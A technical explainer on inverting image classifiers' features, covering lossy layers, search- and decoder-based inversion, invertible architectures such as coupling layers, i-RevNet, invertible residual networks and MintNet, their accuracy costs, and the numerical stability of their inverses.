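# Invertible neural networks for turning a classifier's features back into images, and the cost in accuracy

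## Why a classifier's features are hard to turn back into an image

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "flamingo" or "school bus". A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The numbers partway through are the network's features. Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures. The features are whatever intermediate numbers result, and because nobody designs them by hand, their meaning is unknown at the start.

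One way to study a classifier's features is to run the computation backwards, from the features to an image that a person can look at. In an ordinary classifier this has no unique answer, because many different images produce the same features. An invertible neural network is built so that no two images produce the same features, and an inverse network computes the exact image from its features.

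### How ordinary layers merge different images

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the standard parts of a convolutional network. In a convolution, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The stride is the distance between one position and the next. A stride of two gives the same result as a stride of one with every other output discarded along each axis, which removes about three quarters of the outputs. Pooling slides a window over the features and replaces its contents with their maximum or average. A window holding 1, 5, 2 and 3 and a window holding 5, 0, 4 and 4 both have the maximum 5, so after max pooling, later layers receive the same value for both. This is useful for classification because the features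 then barely change when an object moves by a pixel.

Between layers, most classifiers of this kind also apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so −1 and −7 both become 0.

A classifier's later layers can hold far fewer values than its input image, which limits how much information about the picture they can keep. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, list the layers of AlexNet, the classifier that most early inversion work examined. Its input has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 values. The first convolution increases this to 290,400, but the pooling after it leaves 69,984, the last pooling layer leaves 9,216, and the output is 1,000 class scores.

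The information a ReLU layer loses can be worked out for each image. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) write a layer as y = ReLU(Ax + b), where A is the weight matrix, and ask which inputs x fit a given output y. Each positive entry of y gives a linear equation for x, while each zero gives only an inequality, because the corresponding entry of Ax + b could be zero or any negative number. If n of the equations are independent, they determine an image with n pixel values. With fewer independent equations, the matching inputs usually form a region, which may be bounded or unbounded.

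They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, using a first layer of 3,500 ReLU units. Test images that gave 784 or more positive outputs could be taken as uniquely determined. For images that gave fewer than 723, infinitely many inputs produced the same outputs, and between these two counts both cases occurred. With a first layer of only 100 units, the researchers altered a "3" until it looked like a "6", and again until it looked like a "4", without changing any of the 100 features.

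Making a ReLU layer wider can keep it from merging different inputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that this requires at least twice as many outputs as inputs, and gives constructions that reach this minimum. Doubling can suffice because a layer can store both ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), whose difference is a. The minimum applies when the layer must distinguish all possible inputs. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) studies the less demanding case in which the data stay within a bounded region. In that case, whether the layer merges inputs depends on the weights, the biases and the region together.

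Another remedy is to replace ReLU with a function that maps different inputs to different outputs, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Behrmann and colleagues point out that the inverse then exists but is unstable. With a factor of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in a negative output becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered input.

### Two older methods, and what they add

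If many images fit the same features, any method that returns a single image has to choose one using a prior, which is an assumption about what images look like.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for the image directly. Write Φ(x) for the features of an image x and Φ₀ for the features to invert. Their method starts from random noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

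‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The left-hand term measures how badly the features match. The prior, R(x), penalises extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Different starting noise produces different pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained five visibly different reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores of one photograph, all practically equivalent to the network. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at various positions and sizes.

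Mahendran and Vedaldi's results depended heavily on the strength of the prior, R(x). Over 100 test photographs, the average mismatch in features at the last layer was 8.5% with their preferred setting and 5.3% with a smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker. But they report that with a much reduced penalty, the images barely resembled natural ones. Much of what made the reconstructions look like photographs therefore came from the prior.

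Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to predict images from features. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and the true pixel values. The best possible prediction under that criterion is the average of all natural images that share the given features, weighted by how common they are:

f̂(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

If two equally common photographs, one with a ball on the left and one with a ball on the right, have identical features, the ideal decoder produces an image with two faint balls, which matches neither photograph. Blur in the decoded image therefore indicates which properties the features do not determine.

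This decoder's prior is implicit in the regularities of the training photographs, and one experiment shows its effect. The researchers computed HOG features, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, from greyscale versions of the images and trained a decoder to output colour. The features contained no colour information, yet the decoder often got sky, sea, grass and trees right. It left people grey in some pictures and painted the wrong colour in others. A viewer with only the decoded picture could not have told the recovered colours from the guessed ones.

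The decoder also took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds reported for the search. From AlexNet's upper layers, it recovered colours and rough positions that the search lost, although the search gave sharper pictures. The pictures differ partly because the search minimises error in feature space, while the decoder minimises error in pixel space.

Work since 2025 has applied both ideas to newer networks. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a decoder on the features of vision models whose weights stay fixed, and *VFMF* (2025) treats it as well known that features with enough capacity are approximately invertible in this sense. The search method has had mixed success. *Readout Representation* (2025) applies a version of it to two widely used image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, and reports that reconstructions from CLIP are unstable and often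 collapse to one uniform colour. *FeatInv* (2025) passes the features to a pretrained diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. This is a far richer prior than a smoothness penalty, and it can convincingly fill in almost any detail the features lack, which makes it harder to judge from the picture alone what the features contained.

### Inversion with no prior at all

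A recent experiment shows what the search produces without a bias towards natural images. It relies on the null space of a matrix W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to the input doesn't change the output, because W(x + v) = Wx. For example, if W adds two numbers together, then (3, 1) and (4, 0) both give 4, and the null space contains their difference, (1, −1). A layer that maps the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 10 numbers has a null space of at least 774 dimensions.

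In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start with the class probabilities they want and work back through the network one layer at a time. They undo the final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) up to a constant, undo the activation function, and apply a pseudoinverse of the weight matrix, leaving out directions in which the inversion would be unstable. Then they add a random vector from the layer's null space. When they reach the pixels, they run the image forwards through the network to check that it gives the intended probabilities.

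The method needs invertible activation functions, so it does not yet cover ReLU. Pattichis and colleagues ran it on fully connected networks with one, two and six layers, trained on MNIST to between 91.5% and 96.9% accuracy. For two transformer classifiers, trained on MNIST to 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy, they used a root-finding algorithm that adjusts a random starting image. All the generated images scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images from the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but the rest looked like random noise.

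These are small-scale results on an easy dataset, but they agree with what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw in a network trained on photographs when they weakened their prior. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) describes a related effect in earlier work by Li and Short, who replaced the part of a real image that lies in the null space of a ReLU network's first weight matrix. A person could no longer recognise the image, but the network classified it exactly as before.

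### An invertible map followed by a head

The alternative is to design the network so that it loses no information until the very end. *MintNet* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2019) splits a classifier into two parts. The first is an invertible map f that takes an image x to a latent code z = f(x), so f⁻¹(z) returns x. The second is the head, which takes z to the class scores. The head cannot be invertible because it reduces many thousands of numbers to ten or a thousand, and all the information loss happens there.

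f cannot use pooling or ordinary strides. A common replacement turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into a single position with four times as many channels, which halves the height and width without discarding anything. The learned layers also need a special form, such as coupling layers, which change one half of the values by a function of the other half.

For f to be a bijection, meaning that every image has exactly one code and every code exactly one image, the latent code must have as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. If f is linear, the reason is again the null space. A matrix with fewer rows than columns always has one, so it gives some pairs of images the same code. For other continuous functions, the same conclusion follows from a theorem in topology. A discontinuous function can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.135 and 0.246 become 0.123456,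 and both can be recovered. The layers of these networks are continuous, so the theorem applies to them.

A code with too many dimensions has the opposite problem, because some codes correspond to no image. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built two versions of a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version adds dimensions by padding its input with zeros, and its inverse recovers every image but is not a true inverse for arbitrary codes. The other version is bijective and keeps 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values in every layer up to the head. Its head averages the code over 49 positions, leaving 3,072 numbers, and then applies a ReLU and a linear map to the 1,000 classes.

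### Density and bits per dimension

An invertible map can also model how likely different images are. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so the model uses a density, which is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume in several dimensions. The probability of landing in a small interval around a point is roughly the density at that point times the interval's width.

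Suppose a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 255 has the latent code z = f(x) = (x − 100)/20, and z follows the standard normal distribution, with density π(z). An interval of width 1 in x becomes an interval of width 1/20 in z. Both intervals must contain the same probability, so p(x) = π(z)/20. At x = 100, z is 0 and π(z) is about 0.399, so p(x) is about 0.020. At x = 140, z is 2 and p(x) falls to about 0.0027.

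With D pixel values the single factor 1/20 turns into a determinant, and the relation is the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log π(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

The Jacobian J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every latent coordinate with respect to every pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around x. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) explains this volume correction in the opposite direction, from code to image, where expanding a region spreads the same probability over more space and lowers the density.

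A normalizing flow is an invertible network trained to maximize the average log p(x) over the training images. Without the determinant term, f could squeeze all images into a tiny region around z = 0, where the normal density is highest, and the model would learn nothing about them.

Researchers usually report the result as bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D, with brightness measured in steps of 1. Lower values are better. In the example, the pixel value 100 takes 5.65 bits and the value 140 takes 8.53. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels takes 8 bits for each, so the normal distribution does better near its centre and worse in its tails. If pixels followed the normal distribution, the average would be 6.37 bits. Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers commonly add random noise of up to one step before computing the density.

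On images treated in this way, Song and colleagues reached 0.98 bits per dimension on MNIST and 3.32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The best published figure for CIFAR-10 had been 3.35. The gap of 0.03 amounts to about 92 bits per image, because each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

### Three separate questions

The reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the result of encoding and then decoding it. For a bijective f, the error is zero in theory, and in practice it depends on rounding. A small error proves little about the classifier, because even f(x) = x has a perfect inverse, and it would leave all the classification to the head placed on top of it.

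Every code of a bijective network decodes to some array of pixel values, but that array need not look like a recognisable image. Jacobsen and colleagues recovered ImageNet photographs from their codes with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. When they decoded points on the straight line between two photographs' codes, the pictures were noisy, though mostly still recognisable. If the network were the identity, f(x) = x, the midpoint would decode to the pixel-by-pixel average of the two photographs.

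An exact inverse restores the whole image, including information the classifier's head does not use, so the decoded image does not by itself show what the classifier uses. In the bijective network of Jacobsen and colleagues, the head depends on the 150,528 latent values only through 3,072 averages. The code, and with it the decoded image, can therefore change in at least 147,456 independent directions without changing any class score. A visible difference between two decoded images may lie partly or wholly in those directions, so one has to check that the difference changes the scores before attributing the classifier's decision to it.

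## Building a classifier whose features can be inverted

An invertible classifier needs layers that compute complicated functions of the image and can still be inverted with little compute. Many networks built for this purpose use coupling layers, which can be inverted without inverting the complicated function.

### Coupling layers

With inputs 3 and 5 and the function F(t) = t², an additive coupling layer passes the 5 on unchanged and adds F(5) = 25 to the 3, so its outputs are 5 and 28. The inverse computes F(5) = 25 again and subtracts it from 28 to recover the 3. F itself has no inverse, because 5 and −5 have the same square, but the layer can still be inverted because both directions evaluate F forwards on the same number.

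Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, built a normalizing flow from such layers. They split the input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and replaced F with a neural network m:

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

The inverse is x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁), which takes no more computation than the forward step. The network m can contain any of the lossy steps of an ordinary classifier. For MNIST, it had five hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. The trick is older than these networks. Jacobsen and colleagues note its similarity to Feistel ciphers in cryptography and to the lifting scheme, a way of computing wavelet transforms.

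A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer changes the other half. In the example, a second layer keeps the 28 and adds F(28) = 784 to the 5, giving 28 and 789. The inverse undoes the layers in reverse order: 789 − 784 = 5, then 28 − 25 = 3.

Two layers change every value, but Dinh and colleagues show that at least three are needed for every input to influence every output, and they generally used four. After two layers, only an amount computed from x₁ has been added to each value in x₂, so that value does not depend on the others in its own half.

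An additive coupling layer shifts values without stretching them, so the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant is 1. The log-determinant term in the change-of-variables formula is then zero for every image, no matter how many of these layers a network stacks. A classifier doesn't need that term, but keeping it at zero restricts a density model. The NICE network therefore ends with a layer that multiplies each value by its own learned factor, which is the same for all images.

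Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, let the factor depend on the image. Their affine coupling layer uses two networks, s for the scale and t for the shift, and multiplies value by value:

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The inverse is x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)). Suppose the layer again keeps the 5, and the networks give exp(s(5)) = 2 and t(5) = 25. The layer turns the 3 into 3 · 2 + 25 = 31, and the inverse recovers it as (31 − 25)/2 = 3. The exponential is always positive, so the inverse never divides by zero.

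The determinant is also easy to compute. The unchanged half makes the Jacobian triangular (all entries on one side of its diagonal are zero), so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, exp(Σ s(x₁)), where the sum runs over all outputs of s. In the example, the determinant is 2. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, computing a general determinant would take on the order of 3,072³, or 29 billion, operations. With an affine coupling layer that splits the image in half, it takes a sum of 1,536 numbers.

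In the comparison by Song and colleagues, NICE reached 4.36 bits per dimension on MNIST and Real NVP reached 1.06. The affine layer accounts for only part of this improvement, because Real NVP also used convolutional networks for s and t, whereas NICE used fully connected networks.

### Replacing strides and pooling

Coupling layers keep the number of values constant, but a classifier also has to combine information from distant parts of the image. Ordinary networks do this by shrinking the grid of positions, so a small kernel covers a larger part of the image. An invertible network can shrink the grid too if it moves the values elsewhere.

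Real NVP does this by squeezing, which rearranges each 2 × 2 block in a channel into four channels at a single position. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours becomes a grid of 112 × 112 with 12 channels, then 56 × 56 with 48, and after five squeezes in total, 7 × 7 with 3,072. A 3 × 3 kernel applied after one squeeze covers 6 × 6 of the original pixels.

Squeezing also affects how the coupling layers can split their input. Before a squeeze, Dinh and colleagues split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so that each pixel's change could depend on unchanged neighbours. After a squeeze, they split the channels. To save computation, they also sent half of the values directly to the latent code at regular intervals and passed only the rest through further layers.

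Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, followed the layout of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and needed substitutes for its two kinds of pooling. For 2 × 2 max-pooling they used the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces the four values of a block with a scaled average and three differences. Take a block with 1 and 5 in its upper row and 2 and 3 in its lower row:

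- scaled average: (1 + 5 + 2 + 3)/2 = 5.5
- left minus right: (1 − 5 + 2 − 3)/2 = −2.5
- top minus bottom: (1 + 5 − 2 − 3)/2 = 0.5
- one diagonal minus the other: (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/2 = −1.5

Half the sum of these four results is 1, the value in the upper left corner, and changing some of the signs before adding gives the 5, the 2 and the 3. A block holding 5, 0, 4 and 4 has the same maximum, but its Haar transform is 6.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 2.5, so the two blocks remain distinct. The transform replaces max-pooling in halving the grid's height and width, but it doesn't compute a maximum, so the coupling layers have to do any selection of strong responses.

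At the end of ResNet-50, average pooling reduces each channel's 7 × 7 grid to its mean. Mackowiak and colleagues replaced this step with the discrete cosine transform, which describes a grid as a sum of cosine patterns, from a uniform one to rapidly alternating ones. For a row of two values, 3 and 5, it gives a coefficient of (3 + 5)/√2 ≈ 5.66 for the uniform pattern and (3 − 5)/√2 ≈ −1.41 for the alternating one. The uniform pattern's coefficient is the mean times a constant, so the network still computes what average pooling did. The other 48 coefficients of each channel preserve the information that averaging would discard.

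Keeping the number of values constant makes the invertible network unusually narrow at the start and wide at the end. On the 56 × 56 grid, it has 48 channels where ResNet-50 has 256, and on the 7 × 7 grid it has 3,072 where ResNet-50 has 2,048. ResNet-50 expands the image to about 800,000 values early on and ends with about 100,000 before pooling. Experiments with i-RevNet suggest that the narrow start affects accuracy.

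### i-RevNet on ImageNet

ResNet-50 consists of residual blocks, each of which adds the output of a few convolutions to its own input. RevNet, which Gomez and colleagues published in 2017, rearranged these blocks into additive couplings. It still had max-pooling and other lossy downsampling between groups of blocks, so only parts of the network were invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues built i-RevNet by replacing those steps with a reshuffling of pixels into channels.

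Each i-RevNet block works like the example with 3 and 5. It adds a function of one half to the other half, then swaps the halves. The function is a sequence of three convolutions with kernels of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1, each preceded by batch normalization, which rescales the features, and a ReLU. The middle convolution has only a quarter as many channels as the other two. On its own this sequence would lose much of the information, but the coupling that contains it can still be inverted.

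The injective version of the network turns the photograph into a 56 × 56 grid with 48 channels and then adds 48 channels of zeros, which doubles the number of values to about 300,000. It has 56 layers, as RevNet does. The bijective version adds no channels, so it keeps the photograph's 150,528 values. Its layers are therefore narrower, and Jacobsen and colleagues gave it 100 blocks and 300 layers so that it would have a similar number of parameters to RevNet.

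They trained both versions on ImageNet with the same procedure as RevNet, for 600,000 steps of 256 photographs each. The table shows the top-1 error, the share of validation photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | What the inverse covers | Layers | Parameters | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no inverse | 50 | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | single blocks only | 56 | 28 million | 25.2% |
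| i-RevNet, injective | codes of images | 56 | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | all codes | 300 | 29 million | 26.7% |

The injective version matches ResNet-50's accuracy, but with seven times as many parameters. At roughly equal size, the bijective version makes 1.5 more errors per hundred photographs than RevNet and two more than ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues find the gap unsurprising, because the bijective version cannot widen its early layers as the other networks do. They also tried few training settings and expect more tuning to narrow the gap, but their experiments do not show how much each cause contributes.

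### Does a classifier have to discard information?

Before i-RevNet, many researchers believed that networks classify well because they progressively discard information irrelevant to the class. Under the information bottleneck principle of Tishby and colleagues, an ideal representation carries as little information about the input as possible while keeping the information about the label. Images are hard to recover from the upper layers of ordinary classifiers, which seemed to fit this view.

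i-RevNet is a counterexample to the claim that the loss is necessary in the feature layers. Every layer up to the head determines the image, and the injective version still classifies as accurately as ResNet-50. What the experiment rules out is that a good classifier has to discard information before the head.

If the layers discard nothing, they must make classification easier in another way. Jacobsen and colleagues took 120,000 photographs from 100 of the ImageNet classes and extracted the bijective network's features at each depth. They averaged these features over all positions, then used them to train a linear classifier and another that assigned each photograph the class of its nearest neighbour in feature space. The accuracy of both classifiers rose with depth, steeply over the last three layers, and an ordinary ResNet showed a similar progression. The layers thus move photographs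 of the same class closer together and make the classes separable by flat boundaries.

They also measured how many directions in the final features this separation needs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then kept only the leading directions and classified again. Accuracy fell noticeably only when they kept about 200 or fewer of the 3,072 directions that remain after averaging. The network therefore seems to concentrate what it needs to tell the classes apart in a small part of the code, so the head can ignore the rest.

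The conclusion has two limits. First, averaging over positions loses information, so these measurements describe a summary of the code rather than the whole code. Second, an invertible layer can shrink a difference between two images almost to nothing without erasing it, and the bijective network does this in many directions. The information is still present mathematically, but a later layer working with rounded numbers may hardly be able to use it, so in practice the network may behave much like one that discards information.

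### Residual blocks with a bounded stretch

Coupling layers split their input into halves, and the choice of split affects the results. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) showed how to invert a standard residual block, y = x + g(x), without splitting the input. The block is invertible if the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two points, is below 1.

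Two different inputs can't share an output. If a and b have the same output, then a + g(a) = b + g(b), so a − b = g(b) − g(a). But g always brings distinct points closer together, so g(b) − g(a) is shorter than a − b unless a and b are the same point.

The inverse has no formula, but a simple iteration finds it. The iteration starts with the guess x₀ = y and repeatedly computes xₙ₊₁ = y − g(xₙ). For g(x) = x/2, the input 2 gives the output 3. The guesses after 3 are 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, each half as far from 2 as the one before. The smaller the Lipschitz constant, the faster the guesses converge.

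To enforce the condition, Behrmann and colleagues limited how much each convolution inside g can stretch a vector. During training, they estimated each convolution's largest stretch factor and scaled its weights down whenever the estimate exceeded a chosen number c below 1. ReLU and similar functions never increase distances, so g as a whole then has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Because the estimate can be too low, they also computed the exact factors after training and found that the condition held.

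The network loses more accuracy when c is smaller. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified 6.69% of test images without the limit, 6.78% with c = 0.9 and 8.71% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the error was 23.97% without the limit, 24.58% with c = 0.9 and 29.45% with c = 0.5. A conventional ResNet with 164 layers reached 5.50% on CIFAR-10 and 24.30% on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-10 gap between this ResNet and the network with c = 0.9 therefore exists even without the limit on g.

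Without the limit, invertibility was a matter of luck. The iteration recovered MNIST digits from an unconstrained network, but on CIFAR-10 it failed.

Behrmann and colleagues padded the three colour channels of their classifiers' input with zeros to make 16, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values has a code with 16,384. As with the injective i-RevNet, some codes correspond to no image, because they decode to an array whose 13 extra channels are not all zero.

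### Masked convolutions

MintNet, the network of Song and colleagues, puts the pixel values in a fixed order and masks the convolution weights so that each output depends only on the input at the same place in the order and on earlier ones. Consider a layer with two values:

z₁ = 2x₁,  z₂ = 3x₂ + x₁²

The inputs 3 and 5 give 6 and 24. The inverse first finds x₁ = 3 from the first output, which depends on x₁ alone. It then subtracts 9 from 24 and divides by 3 to find x₂ = 5. This works for any number of values as long as each output always rises, or always falls, with its own input. MintNet ensures this by constraining the signs of certain weights and using activation functions that never decrease. As in coupling layers, the Jacobian is triangular, so computing its exact determinant takes little computation.

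Solving for the values one after another would take 3,072 steps per layer on a CIFAR-10 image. Song and colleagues instead update all values at once. They run the current guess through the layer, compare the result with the desired output, and correct each value by the difference divided by the slope of that output with respect to its own input. In the example, the guess (0, 0) gives the outputs 0 and 0, which are too low by 6 and 24. Dividing by the slopes 2 and 3 gives the new guess (3, 8). Its outputs are 6 and 33, so the second is now 9 too high, and the second value drops by 3 to the correct answer of 5. On CIFAR-10 the procedure converged within 120 steps. Convergence is guaranteed only if the starting guess is close enough to the solution, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for invertible residual networks.

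In a single masked layer, early pixels receive no information about later ones. MintNet therefore pairs each layer with one that uses the reverse order, and squeezes the grid between pairs.

As a classifier, MintNet reached 99.6% accuracy on MNIST, the same as a ResNet of similar design. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.2%, compared with 92.6% for the ResNet. Both networks classified all their training images correctly, so MintNet had enough capacity to fit the labels, and the 1.4-point difference arose on new images.

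### Flows built from transformers, and other recent work

Masked layers belong to a wider family called autoregressive flows, which shift and scale each value by amounts computed from all earlier values. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that a coupling layer is a special case that leaves the first half of the values unchanged and shifts and scales the second half by amounts computed only from the first. The general form is more flexible but slower to invert. A coupling layer needs one pass in either direction, while a masked autoregressive flow for D values needs one pass to encode an image and D passes to decode one.

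TarFlow (December 2024) uses a transformer in this role. A transformer is a network that uses self-attention to combine information across the elements of a sequence. TarFlow cuts the image into patches, and each of its layers transforms a patch by amounts that a transformer computes from the patches before it. Encoding can process all patches in parallel because the whole image is available, but decoding has to recover each patch before it can start on the next. A classifier built this way would benefit from parallel encoding during training, but decoding many altered codes afterwards would be slow.

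TarFlow is designed to generate images, and a good density model isn't necessarily a good classifier. Behrmann and colleagues tested this with Glow, a 2018 flow that combines coupling layers with learned 1 × 1 convolutions. Glow models CIFAR-10 better than their invertible residual network does, at 3.35 bits per dimension against 3.45. When they retrained Glow purely as a classifier, it misclassified 12.4% to 12.6% of the test images, depending on the variant. An invertible residual network matched as closely as possible in layers and channels misclassified 8.0%.

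Coupling layers alone cannot explain Glow's weak result, because an i-RevNet, which also uses them, had an error of only 5.6% when Behrmann and colleagues trained it on the same dataset. The rest of the design evidently matters a great deal, so only a direct test could show how well a transformer-based flow classifies.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) also makes self-attention invertible, using the residual approach. It meets the condition of Behrmann and colleagues by scaling the operation until its Lipschitz constant is below 1, then adds the output to the input. Iteration inverts this sum. The layer has no fixed order of patches, so the number of steps depends on the Lipschitz constant and the desired precision, not the length of the sequence.

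Other work keeps convolutions and tries to make them faster to invert. In the thesis *Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models*, Nagar (2025) pads the image on one side only, which makes the matrix of a 3 × 3 convolution triangular, and gives an algorithm that inverts it in parallel. Nagar also splits the channels into four groups instead of two for coupling. The thesis compares these designs on CIFAR-10 by bits per dimension, which measures density estimation rather than classification accuracy.

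Flows are still hard to use on large images, mainly because of the computation they require. In the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), Shirvani writes that a flow's design is restricted by the need to be invertible and to have a determinant that can be computed efficiently, and that these restrictions can make training and sampling at high resolution computationally demanding. A classifier that uses only the inverse avoids some of this computation because it doesn't need the determinant.

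### What speaks for each design

Coupling layers have the clearest advantage for decoding because their inverse is a formula that takes as much computation as the forward pass. An invertible residual network needs 5 to 20 iterations per block before the reconstruction error becomes imperceptible. Behrmann and colleagues decoded 100 CIFAR-10 images this way in 0.15 to 0.75 seconds. That is fast enough for inspecting single images, but the time adds up when a method decodes thousands of codes during a search. The table lists these decoding requirements alongside the errors on CIFAR-10.

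| Network | CIFAR-10 error | Error of a non-invertible comparison | Steps to invert a layer or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-RevNet | 5.6% | 5.5% (ResNet-164) | 1 |
| Invertible residual network, c = 0.9 | 6.8% | 6.7% (same design without the limit) | 5 to 20 |
| MintNet | 8.8% | 7.4% (similar ResNet) | up to 120 |

The networks differ in size and training, so the gap within each row is more informative than the order of the rows. Those gaps are small, between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

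Coupling layers also save memory during training. To compute how each weight should change, an ordinary network stores every layer's features during the forward pass. A network of couplings can discard them and recompute each layer's input from its output. In the bijective i-RevNet, storing just the output of each of the 100 blocks would take about 60 megabytes per photograph at four bytes per value, or 15 gigabytes for a batch of 256. Recomputation avoids this storage, which makes a network of 300 layers practical. However, Jacobsen and colleagues report that i-RevNets took a third longer to train than plain RevNets, because i-RevNet layers have more channels.

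Invertible residual networks use a familiar design and need no split. Behrmann and colleagues trained them with standard settings, whereas Glow required a different optimizer and much smaller learning rates. Each block also has a guaranteed bound on how much its inverse can magnify an error, which coupling layers lack. However, limiting the weights slows training, and they measured an increase from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per batch of 128 images. Anyone who also wants a density needs the determinant, which the method can only approximate, and the approximation multiplied the computing time by about four. MintNet computes the determinant exactly and, as a density model for CIFAR-10, needed 60% fewer parameters than Glow.

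More recently, *VINA* (Shekhar, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also found couplings more efficient than invertible residual networks. It compared them on inverse problems, where the task is to infer unknown causes from measurements, and did not test image classification.

The classification results for photographs at full ImageNet resolution come from i-RevNet and the network of Mackowiak and colleagues, which are both coupling designs. The classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues and of Song and colleagues worked on images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. At full resolution, a coupling design's invertibility comes with more parameters, more computation or lower accuracy. The injective i-RevNet has seven times the parameters of ResNet-50, and the network of Mackowiak and colleagues needs about twice the parameters and twice the computation. The bijective i-RevNet is close to ResNet-50 in size and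 two percentage points less accurate, but any code in its latent space decodes to an array with the dimensions of a photograph.

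## Checking that the inverse works numerically

The inverses of coupling layers and residual blocks are exact if every number has unlimited digits. A computer usually stores a neural network's numbers in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and rounds the result of every operation. Some networks magnify these rounding errors so much during decoding that the image is unrecognisable or contains no valid numbers.

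### How rounding errors grow

Suppose an affine coupling layer multiplies a value by 0.01 and adds 0.5, on a computer that keeps seven significant digits. The input 0.1234567 becomes 0.001234567, which still has seven significant digits. Adding 0.5 gives 0.501234567, which the computer rounds to 0.5012346. To invert the layer, the computer subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.01, which gives 0.12346. The result has two fewer digits than the input because dividing by 0.01 multiplied the rounding error by 100.

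With three such layers, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the latent code grows to 10⁻⁵, then 10⁻³, then 0.1. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, an error of 0.1 is easy to see. In the example, the code after three layers is 0.5050501, and decoding it gives 0.1 instead of 0.1234567.

Without the addition, multiplying by 0.01 and then dividing by 0.01 would keep nearly all seven digits. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) explains that a computer lines up the digits of two numbers before adding them and drops the digits of the smaller number that no longer fit. An additive coupling layer also loses digits this way, but its inverse doesn't divide, so it doesn't magnify the loss by a scale factor.

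Other layers that rescale their input have the same weakness. Hascoet, Febvre and colleagues (2019), in *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training*, analysed a batch normalization layer with two channels, one multiplied by 1 and the other by ρ. Going forwards and back, the scaling of the signal cancels out. The error only enters after the forward scaling, so the division by ρ magnifies it. Inverting the layer multiplies the ratio of squared signal to squared error by

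α = 4 / ((1 + 1/ρ²)(1 + ρ²))

For ρ = 1, α is 1 and nothing is lost. For ρ = 0.1, α is about 0.04, so the ratio becomes 25 times worse in one layer. i-RevNet also uses batch normalization, but only inside its coupling functions, which it never has to invert.

### Measuring the round trip

The usual test computes the relative reconstruction error, which is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the image, with both written as vectors of pixel values:

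‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ / ‖x‖

A thorough check measures the reconstruction error on training images, test images, random noise and images from other datasets, because a network can be stable near its training data and fail elsewhere. It records the mean error, the largest error and the number of infinite or invalid results. It also includes a search for images with especially large errors, since a random sample may contain none.

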